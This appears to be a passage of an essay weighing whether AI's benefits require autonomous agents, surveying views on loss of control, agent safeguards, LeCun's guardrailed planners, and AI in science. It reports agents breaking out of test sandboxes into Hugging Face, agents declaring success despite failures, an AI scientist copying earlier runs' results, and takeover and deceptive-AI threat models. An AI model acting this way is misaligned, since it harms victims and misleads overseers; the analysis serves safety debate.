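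Bengio is still worried about what companies are doing. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In October he published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His optimism is about what is technically possible. He told Wiblin that a dictatorship built on AI was now probably more likely than loss of control, because he could see a way to prevent the latter. This is puzzling, because a solution lowers the risk only if companies adopt it, and in the same interview he worried that they might not even pay attention.

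### Allies who draw the line elsewhere

In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, and it does nothing on its own. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. Aguirre accepts systems like these, which he calls tools, and thinks they can provide most of what people want from AI. He thinks the danger begins when a system is strong in all three properties, because it could then replace people instead of helping them.

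Aguirre's three properties resemble LawZero's pillars, but his "autonomy" covers both having goals and being able to act on them, and he splits intelligence into how capable a system is and how widely its abilities range. He would therefore restrict things that Bengio leaves alone. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train or run an AI, along with strict liability for harm done by systems that combine all three properties. The safe agent that Bengio now hopes to build would also combine them. Proving that it would not deceive anyone would answer only part of Aguirre's objection, because he also fears what happens to people's work and power when machines can do everything people do.

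Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion without relying on superintelligence. Their February 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ranks systems by how much control the user hands over. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is a system that writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that each step up increases the risk to people of ordinary harms such as leaked private data, security failures and misplaced trust. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers wrongly showed some 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other systems.

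This argument needs fewer assumptions than Bengio's. It would hold even if no AI ever acquired a hidden goal, because a fully autonomous system can do damage through a simple mistake when nobody can catch it. Mitchell and her co-authors also propose a less restrictive limit than Bengio does. They accept agents that are partly autonomous and remain under human control, and nearly every company could say its products fit that description. An agent that works alone for a week and has an off switch is hard to place on their scale, though it is much closer to what the developers want than to what Bengio recommended in 2025.

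Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the whole line of work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Their argument doesn't rely on the precautionary principle, because they expect disaster rather than treating its probability as unknown. On that view, even centuries of delay would be justified. They call for an international treaty to monitor advanced chips and halt the race to more capable AI, and they want governments to be ready to uphold it by force. They hope the problem can be solved later, partly by making people smarter.

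Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bengio about whether an AI can be highly intelligent without having goals. They argue that an AI that becomes good enough at hard problems will behave as though it wants things, because solving such problems requires persistence and finding ways around obstacles. Training for success would then produce this behavior along with the skill, whatever the developers intended. Bengio would reply that his Predictor learns to explain past data and gets no reward for succeeding at anything. If that is enough to keep goals out of a system as capable as the best scientists, his approach offers the benefits that Yudkowsky and Soares would postpone. Otherwise, capping intelligence is the only one of these proposals that still addresses the danger they describe.

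## The case that controlling agents is an ordinary engineering problem

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think AI needs neither the cap on intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares propose nor the goal-free core that Bengio proposes. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, and their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains how people could control it by familiar means. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal too.

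### Power rather than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as happening in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and people then lose control of those systems. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better tools. Intelligence alone would likewise give an AI little power. Those who fear superintelligence generally assume that it would gain power, so they concentrate on making sure that a powerful AI would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining that much power. In LawZero's terms, they would restrict affordances and leave the other two pillars alone.

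Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's plan in "AI as Normal Technology" would fail if an AI could outwit everyone guarding it. They doubt that it could, because the guards would have AI too. They also argue that machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards speed, which few real tasks do. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters more here, since an AI that could persuade its guards to do anything would get past most safeguards.

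They also expect organisations to hand over power slowly. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

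Slow adoption gives people time to notice bad behaviour while the stakes are low. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. One objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI to detect deception, and keeping defences outside the model.

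*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability to be zero. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements showed that it would miss. The comparison is imperfect because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, while measuring an asteroid does not change its course. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects classifying risks as speculative and then giving them low priority.

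### Ordinary safeguards for an agent

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve everything an agent does. They think the person would end up as a rubber stamp, or a competitor without that requirement would win. Most of the controls they prefer come from computer security and from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, they might look like this:

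| Safeguard | What it would mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can read invoices and make payments, but cannot open the payroll or install software |
| Fail-safe | If it receives contradictory instructions, it stops paying |
| Circuit breaker | Payments freeze when the day's total passes a limit |
| Reversible actions | The bank holds each payment for a day, so staff can cancel it |
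| Escalation | It asks a person about any supplier it has not dealt with before |
| Audit | Inspectors test it before it starts work and at intervals afterwards |

None of these measures requires the agent to have good intentions. But they suit an agent with one job better than a general-purpose agent, which is useful because it can do many things. A company could grant and withdraw permissions task by task, but each long project would need many permissions at once. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the temptation to let AI complete ever larger tasks from end to end, and say that doing so would make the AI harder to understand and control. They expect the added risk to discourage companies from going too far.

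*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI one of the more formal methods for finding gaps in such arrangements. Analysts draw the whole system, including its staff and managers, as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. They then ask how each instruction could cause harm if missing, wrong or badly timed. For example, an off switch is little use if the operator sees the agent's activity an hour late. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, similarly treats loss of control as a process, often a vicious cycle, rather than a single moment.

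Engineers get much of their confidence from combining safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a million. But if a single trick defeats all of them, they will still miss one in 100. Unlike a faulty valve, an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions can find such tricks. Ajeya Cotra raised a related problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her debate with Narayanan in Asterisk. If AI systems are misaligned and collectively very powerful, the ones people rely on to check the others might cooperate with them instead.

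MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, also objects to the comparison with other industries. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) points out that the law requires anyone running a nuclear plant to understand its mechanisms deeply and to have enough redundancy that operators can often recover from several unprecedented failures. AI developers understand their models far less well. The controls in the table are designed to work without such understanding, but without it nobody can calculate how often they will fail.

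Companies also have to want the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was the most cautious of four developers and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove which harms a recommendation algorithm caused. An agent that crashed a payment system would be closer to the self-driving case, since people could trace the damage to it.

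### What 2026 did to the argument from slow adoption

By March 2026 people had adopted language-model tools faster than smartphones, according to *From language models to world models*, which Chatellier (2026) wrote for the French data protection authority. This is consistent with the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already distinguished how many people use a technology from how much they rely on it. They cited a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI industry itself is a harder case for them, because adoption there is both fast and intensive. The agents in OpenAI's research organisation were already running for more hours than its staff worked.

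*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the inference rather than the facts. It argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it does not follow that they will stay gradual, or that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan accepted part of this. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems improving themselves. He took that possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it".

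The agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests, and the model chiefly responsible was for internal research only. The break-in exposed another gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they had written in 2025 that the risks came mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Slow adoption keeps hospitals and banks from relying on an agent too soon, but it does not stop the agent from attacking them while its developer is testing it.

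In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded on 14 September that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, so they had not expected it to become good at hacking so soon. They now think it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage over defenders.

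Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents mainly as a security failure, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Many security specialists agree. A writer for the security site WeLiveSecurity blamed the humans who failed to control the agents. But Kapoor and Narayanan now call control an unsolved problem, and say that control will keep pace with AI only if companies invest in research, turn the results into usable tools and change how they run themselves. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. This is a considerable retreat from the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs, although they remain "cautiously optimistic". They still expect more from an extra dollar spent on control than from one spent on alignment.

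They also think the incidents support their view that trouble will build up gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. This is some evidence that warnings will come early, but an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record. Narayanan had told Cotra that he expected a warning before it was too late, and that if none came, it would most likely be because people had not measured the right things.

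### LeCun's planning agents

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, now chairs AMI Labs. He wants to build highly capable agents, but not out of language models, and argues that their safety should come from the way they choose actions. His view conflicts with Bengio's 2025 position because LeCun's agents would have explicit goals. It also differs from the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely mostly on safeguards outside the AI.

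In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, contrasted two kinds of agent. One based on a language model goes straight from a situation to an action, without a way to imagine what the action will do. This understates current models, which write out their reasoning before they act, but nothing forces the action to follow from the reasoning. LeCun's agent would choose its actions by searching for a plan:

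1. It turns what its sensors detect into a compact description of the situation, and adds what it remembers.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which has learned how things respond to actions, predicts the situation after the first action. It then uses that prediction to predict the effect of the next one, and so on to the end of the plan.
4. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, while guardrail objectives measure how dangerous the predicted situations are.
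5. The agent adjusts the plan and repeats the prediction until it finds the lowest total cost it can.
6. It carries out the start of the plan, observes the result and plans again.

In its simplest form, the agent minimises

total cost = task cost of the final situation + guardrail costs of the situations along the way

LeCun's proposed agent would plan long tasks at several levels. In his example, someone in a New York office wants to be in Paris. The top level plans to reduce the distance to Paris and sets the level below the subgoal of reaching the airport. That level plans a taxi ride, and a lower level plans the trip down to the street. Guardrails apply at each level. The world model learns mostly by observation, for instance from video, and LeCun would use reinforcement learning only to correct it when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

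He calls this design controllable because the agent can act only through the search, so the guardrails affect every choice it makes. Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests, by contrast, only makes dangerous answers less likely. LeCun (2024) summarized the difference on a slide as "By design, not by fine-tuning." *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an outside assessment, judged that the design would also be much easier to interpret, because the planning is explicit and the world model only predicts.

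### Whether the guardrails would hold

Whether guardrails keep an agent safe depends on what they measure and how much weight they carry. Suppose a robot bringing coffee picks the route with the lowest total penalty, counting one point per second plus a guardrail penalty of 50 points multiplied by the chance of bumping into someone. A short route through a crowd takes 10 seconds and has a 20% chance of a collision, for a total of 20 points. A longer, empty route takes 25 seconds and totals 25 points, so the robot goes through the crowd. Doubling the guardrail penalty would make it take the longer route, but if the customer were in a hurry and the penalty per second doubled too, it would still go through the crowd.

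An absolute limit would fix that, for example by ruling out every plan with more than a 0.1% chance of a collision. But it would cover only collisions. If nobody had written a guardrail about hot coffee, the robot would choose plans without regard to whether they spilled it on a child. Guardrails also can't respond to dangers that the world model leaves out. LeCun wants the model to ignore irrelevant detail, which makes prediction manageable, but the model could discard a danger as irrelevant.

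Better planning can make such mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the guardrails wrongly rate one plan in 10,000 as safe, and that plan is the quickest. An agent that compares 100 randomly chosen plans has about a 1% chance of finding it. One that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find and choose it. This can happen without any hostile motive, because the agent picks the quickest plan rated safe.

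LeCun has not explained how to write guardrails that avoid these problems. In his original 2022 design, he mentioned cost terms for safety but did not specify them, as *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* noted, and his 2026 slides include guardrails in the diagrams without defining any. He argues that engineers would develop them as they developed safe aircraft. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks careful engineering and regulation could reduce the risk to a level similar to that of aircraft. But aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, and a loss of control might not allow a second attempt. So far he has demonstrated planning only in robots, which is too limited a test of whether guardrails would hold in a general-purpose agent.

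Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, LeCun did not soften his view after the incidents. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, he had said that blocking an AI because one thinks it is dangerous was like medieval obscurantism (Alcolea, 2026, *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*). By 1 October he had "zero concerns" about the incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called them "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. He said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that progress was too gradual for an overwhelmingly powerful AI to appear suddenly. He added that developers could fine-tune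 language models not to give dangerous answers, the method he had previously contrasted with safety by design.

LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI disagrees, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. If LeCun is right, the agents pursued the objective people gave them by a route nobody had thought to rule out. That would be a warning for his own design, because an agent that searches for the plan that best satisfies its objective would be especially good at finding such routes.

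## Whether the benefits in science and medicine depend on autonomous agents

AI's record in science and medicine is the best available test of Bengio's claim that people can get the benefits of AI without agents. Some of the best-known results came from systems that only make predictions, and others came from systems that order tests or choose experiments. A result supports the developers' case for agents only if autonomy contributed something that people acting on an AI's advice could not have done nearly as fast.

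### Systems that only predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take years. AlphaFold, which Hassabis offers as his proof of concept, predicts the position of each atom from the sequence of amino acids and gives a measure of confidence. Google DeepMind trained it mainly on shapes that laboratories had already measured. In 2020 it won CASP, a contest whose organisers hold back newly measured shapes until the entries are in, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

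Newer systems predict more of what a drug designer needs to know, and these gains did not come from giving the AI more ways to act. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in June 2025, estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. It came close to the accuracy of detailed physical simulations and ran about 1,000 times faster. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its system had more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, on a hard test of how drugs fit unfamiliar proteins.

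Conventional weather models solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned to forecast from 39 years of weather data. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, then feeds that prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. It beat the leading physics-based model on about 90% of measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics-based model, put its own AI model into service in February 2025. Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, can produce hundreds of possible forecasts from one starting point, which helps forecasters judge how likely extreme weather is.

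GraphCast forecasts in 40 steps, but it is not an agent, because it does not choose any of them for their effect on the weather. But protein structure prediction and weather forecasting both had unusually good data. Laboratories had measured about 170,000 protein shapes, and weather services had recorded the atmosphere for decades. Amodei wants his virtual biologist to work on questions for which nobody has collected such data. For those questions, someone has to run the experiments before a pure predictor can help.

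### Diagnosis in a simulated clinic

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has limited autonomy. It coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis (Dmytro Syzov, InternetUA, 2026). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the latest results on 22 October, alongside a paper in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% of them with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

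In 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, by King and Nori, reported a score of up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. The new score is about the same, but letting the doctors look things up reduced the gap to a factor of 2.3. These doctors were also generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. Because the cases were simulated, unnecessary biopsies could not harm patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians.

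The autonomy here consists of choosing what to ask and which test to order next. A doctor could order each test on the system's recommendation and lose little time, since approving a test is usually quicker than getting the result. Much of the system's advantage also has other sources. Syzov reported that, in the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel arrangement added to it. Smithsonian magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* reports that in a study from April 2026, an earlier OpenAI model outperformed physicians at diagnosing real emergency patients from their written records alone, without ordering any tests.

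### AI scientists at the bench

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin come closer to what Amodei has in mind, because they propose research of their own. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes Co-Scientist, a system of several agents built on Google's Gemini models. Some agents generate hypotheses, while others criticise them, rank them in a tournament of simulated debates and rework the best. Google's team asked the system to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five to test, of which three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this cancer, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three of those to test, and one, KIRA6, also inhibited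 leukaemia cells.

KIRA6 worked best against one type of leukaemia cell, producing half its maximum effect at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. The same effect in non-cancerous cells took 180 nanomolar, so there might be a dose that kills that type of leukaemia cell and spares healthy ones. But for two of the other three leukaemia types it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more toxic to the healthy cells than to those cancers.

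Co-Scientist did about as well on liver fibrosis. Experts chose three targets from its list, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers. In another test, it took two days to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A research group had already found the same explanation but had not published it.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) tested Robin, an AI system that needs only the name of a disease to begin, on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed about 550 papers, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, suggested a way to measure this and listed 30 drugs to try. It then analysed the first test results, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and suggested more drugs. The best of them was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for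 glaucoma.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil made the cells 7.5 times as good at clearing debris, but a human analysis of the same experiment found that it made them only 1.75 times as good. If the human figure is right, a system working alone would have planned its next experiments around an effect about four times too large. An update to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues' *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) reports that the team has since confirmed findings in cells taken directly from human eyes. It also describes a second drug, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

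Neither system ran its own experiments, but OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that could run them. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply using machinery extracted from cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, according to R&D World. It cut the cost of the protein by 40%, to $422 a gram, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the yield per litre rose by 27%.

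People and machines divided the work as follows:

| Stage | Co-Scientist | Robin | GPT-5 at Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | People | People |
| Proposing ideas | AI | AI | AI |
| Choosing what to test | Experts, from the AI's list | People, from the top of the AI's list | AI |
| Running experiments | People | People, who also wrote the detailed protocols | Robots |
| Analysing results | People | AI, after people said what kind of analysis they wanted | AI |

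The Ginkgo experiment is the best evidence here that autonomy helps, because having a person approve and carry out 200 experiments a day would slow the work greatly. But the AI could only specify mixtures for the machines to prepare. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review, similarly describes autonomous laboratories as closing parts of the research cycle "in a bounded apparatus".

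Such a laboratory doesn't necessarily need a general-purpose model either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that automated laboratories commonly use statistical methods to choose experiments. One such method is Bayesian optimisation, which estimates which experiment is most likely to bring an improvement or useful information. A-Lab used related methods to make new inorganic materials in 2023, and SAMPLE designed and tested proteins in repeated cycles. Language models save people from writing special software for each task, but they also make errors more serious, because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

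People can also keep some control without approving everything. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that chooses and interprets measurements within limits that people set in advance. Any operation that changes the state of the laboratory needs authorisation. The agent's ranking of the chemicals under test matched that of a conventional program, and chemists confirmed its readings. In *LabApprentice* (2026), people designed the experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) rates a laboratory as less autonomous if a person must approve each routine physical step, but not necessarily if people only watch and can stop it. That second kind of oversight slows the work much less.

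### Where AI scientists fall short

Robin and Co-Scientist worked by connecting facts already in the literature. The British research agency ARIA tested whether an AI could discover rules it could not have read about. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. Their AI scientist, Albert, had up to 24 hours in each world to experiment with simulated instruments. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out every relationship in the world about cause and effect. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five laws.

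The scoring was generous, since it counted the best of three attempts and ignored wrong answers. But scores had risen sharply in the previous six months, and stronger models have come out since the June tests, so the failures may already be out of date.

Another of ARIA's findings, which may last longer, came from a separate task in which Albert had to combine 40 ingredients into the best possible material. Rowstron and Chadha let some versions write their own code or keep notes on strategy from earlier attempts, and were surprised by how little this helped. Some models used the code well, while others got stuck on programs too large to finish. As with MAI-DxO, a better model seems to have mattered more than extra software built around it. This is mildly encouraging for Bengio, who wants intelligence without affordances, but developers have also been training newer models to act, so the comparison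 does not separate the effect of intelligence from that of agency.

Giving Albert extra access also caused problems. When it could see the logs of earlier runs, it sometimes tried to look up their discoveries instead of making its own, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, gave a team of AI agents more freedom, asking it to take four machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper. Three failed, and a conference for AI-written papers accepted the fourth. When an experiment became difficult, the agents tended to replace the new method with a simpler, familiar one, which defeated the purpose of the project. They also declared success despite obvious failures. The models dated from 2025, and OpenAI's automated intern has since finished well-defined research tasks lasting days. But the main weakness of Trehan and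 Chopra's agents was poor judgement, which does more harm when agents have more autonomy.

### What the mathematics of 2026 required

Thinking is easier to separate from acting in mathematics than in biology, because mathematics requires no lab work. AI solved many famous mathematical problems in 2026, and three of its results show how much its methods can vary.

The most agentic example was a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer can check a proof only if someone spells out every step in a formal language. Anthropic published the first complete formal proof in September. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

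In October an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with no human input. The algorithm, described in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), refuted the widely used assumption that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They verified, simplified and clarified the work but credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, as Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

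Only the Fermat project resembles an office of virtual employees, with agents that divided an enormous job and kept working until the proof was complete, and even its intended result was a text. The 3-SAT model worked autonomously, with nobody steering it, but finding an algorithm does not require any action outside a computer. For the network problem, an AI that answered questions could have been enough, since people did the rest. In all three cases, autonomy was useful for long computation, and people or proof-checking software could verify the output without trusting the AI that produced it.

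*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) points out that candidate solutions in mathematics cost almost nothing to check, so an AI can generate huge numbers of them and keep the best. Biology rarely allows this, because a biomedical test is slow and expensive and provides only part of the information researchers want. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon cure diseases, with or without agents.

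The mathematics also supports Bengio only in part. It shows that an AI can do excellent research with few affordances, but he wants to remove goals as well. Developers trained these models partly by rewarding them for correct answers, and nobody has shown that a system trained without such rewards could have found the same proofs. Ordinary code that repeatedly generates candidate proofs with a predictor and checks each one might find them, but this is a conjecture. An agent working at a computer can also go beyond its task, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

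### How much time faster discovery would save

Most people who hope for cures are hoping for new drugs. The table gives an invented but fairly typical schedule for developing one.

| Step | Years | Does it need action in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to target | 1 | No, mostly reading and data analysis |
| Design molecules that might affect it | 1 | No, mostly prediction |
| Make the molecules and test them on cells | 2 | Yes, by people or robots |
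| Test their safety in animals | 1 | Yes |
| Run trials in people | 6 | Yes |
| Get approval | 1 | Some, mainly preparing documents and answering regulators |

The first three steps are discovery and take four of the twelve years. If AI makes them ten times faster and the rest stays the same, then

new total = 4 ÷ 10 + 8 = 8.4 years

so a tenfold acceleration of discovery saves 3.6 years, or 30%. Even instant discovery would save only four. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes a useful objection to such sums, which is that they rely on how long people take now and not on the minimum the work requires. The eight years in this example could shrink too.

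Suppose AI speeds up only the thinking, which is the first two steps. The total then falls by 1.8 years to 10.2. Automating the laboratory work saves another 1.8 years. In the earlier illustration, a delay of that length in curing cancer would lead to about 17 million deaths. But avoiding that delay doesn't require a general-purpose agent. The laboratory needs robots and a system to choose the next experiment, and Bengio's 2025 proposal allowed narrow agents for such work.

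Better ideas could also shorten trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well might need 1,000 patients instead of 4,000. This is part of why Amodei expects trials to speed up. Better ideas would mean fewer failures too. If one in ten drugs that enter trials now is approved, and better predictions raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments. More effective drugs and better predictions both depend on understanding the disease.

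A drug target chosen by AI has already got much further than anything from Robin or Co-Scientist. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes how software searched the literature and other data, calculated probabilities of success and selected a protein called TNIK. Bengio wants his Predictor to estimate probabilities too. The TNIK project reached Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in patients. The treatments from Robin and Co-Scientist still need further laboratory tests before any trial, according to Nature Asia (2026), although drugs that doctors already prescribe for other conditions can skip some of the early steps.

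General-purpose agents could help most with the administrative work in trials, such as recruiting patients, chasing missing records and preparing documents for regulators. If that work takes two of the six years and agents do it twice as fast, they save a year.

Climate technology requires even more practical work after the research. Suppose a country needs 15 years to replace its coal plants, 3 for research and 12 for permits, factories, power lines and construction. Making the research ten times faster saves 2.7 years, while shortening the rest by a quarter saves 3. Agents might help with the later stages by planning the grid or drafting permit applications. They cannot make people accept a power line next to their homes, and Amodei's own example of nuclear power shows that a technology can work well and still go unused. AI forecasts already help grid operators predict wind and solar output.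 But if deployment is the main constraint, better predictors and automated laboratories will do little to relieve it.

### The argument that ordinary work matters more

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that discussions of AI's benefits put too much weight on research, and that AI will do most of its good by taking over ordinary jobs.

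American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. On these figures, doubling the contribution of research would raise growth from 1.9% to 2.3%. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automated research would add at least a few percentage points to growth, but they expect more from automating labour in general, on which the economy spends about 20 times as much as on research labour.

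They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only 6, such as writing papers and grant applications, require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those 6. The other four involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. They expect that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs, so ordinary work would be automated first.

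The year's results in mathematics partly contradict that order, since AI reached the top of the field while people still did most ordinary jobs. They fit the reasoning behind the prediction better, because mathematics consists almost entirely of the tasks expected to be easiest to automate. In medicine, an AI could do the six reasoning tasks and leave the other eight to people. That would help, but those eight would become the bottleneck. The economists Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern across the economy, where slow tasks are "weak links" that hold back the rest. In their model, automation accelerates growth, but by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would otherwise be.

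The executives defend agents by pointing to cures, but if Erdil and Barnett are right, the economic reason to build agents is that they can process invoices, handle customer service and write software. Their argument also makes the weakness in Bengio's charge of a false choice more serious, because most of the economic gains would come from work that a system that only predicts cannot do.

However, benefits can have value that isn't economic. Curing a retired woman's cancer does not raise output per hour, but few people would consider it less valuable than faster invoice processing. Bengio can therefore argue that non-agentic AI keeps the most important benefits, even though it gives up some of the most profitable ones.

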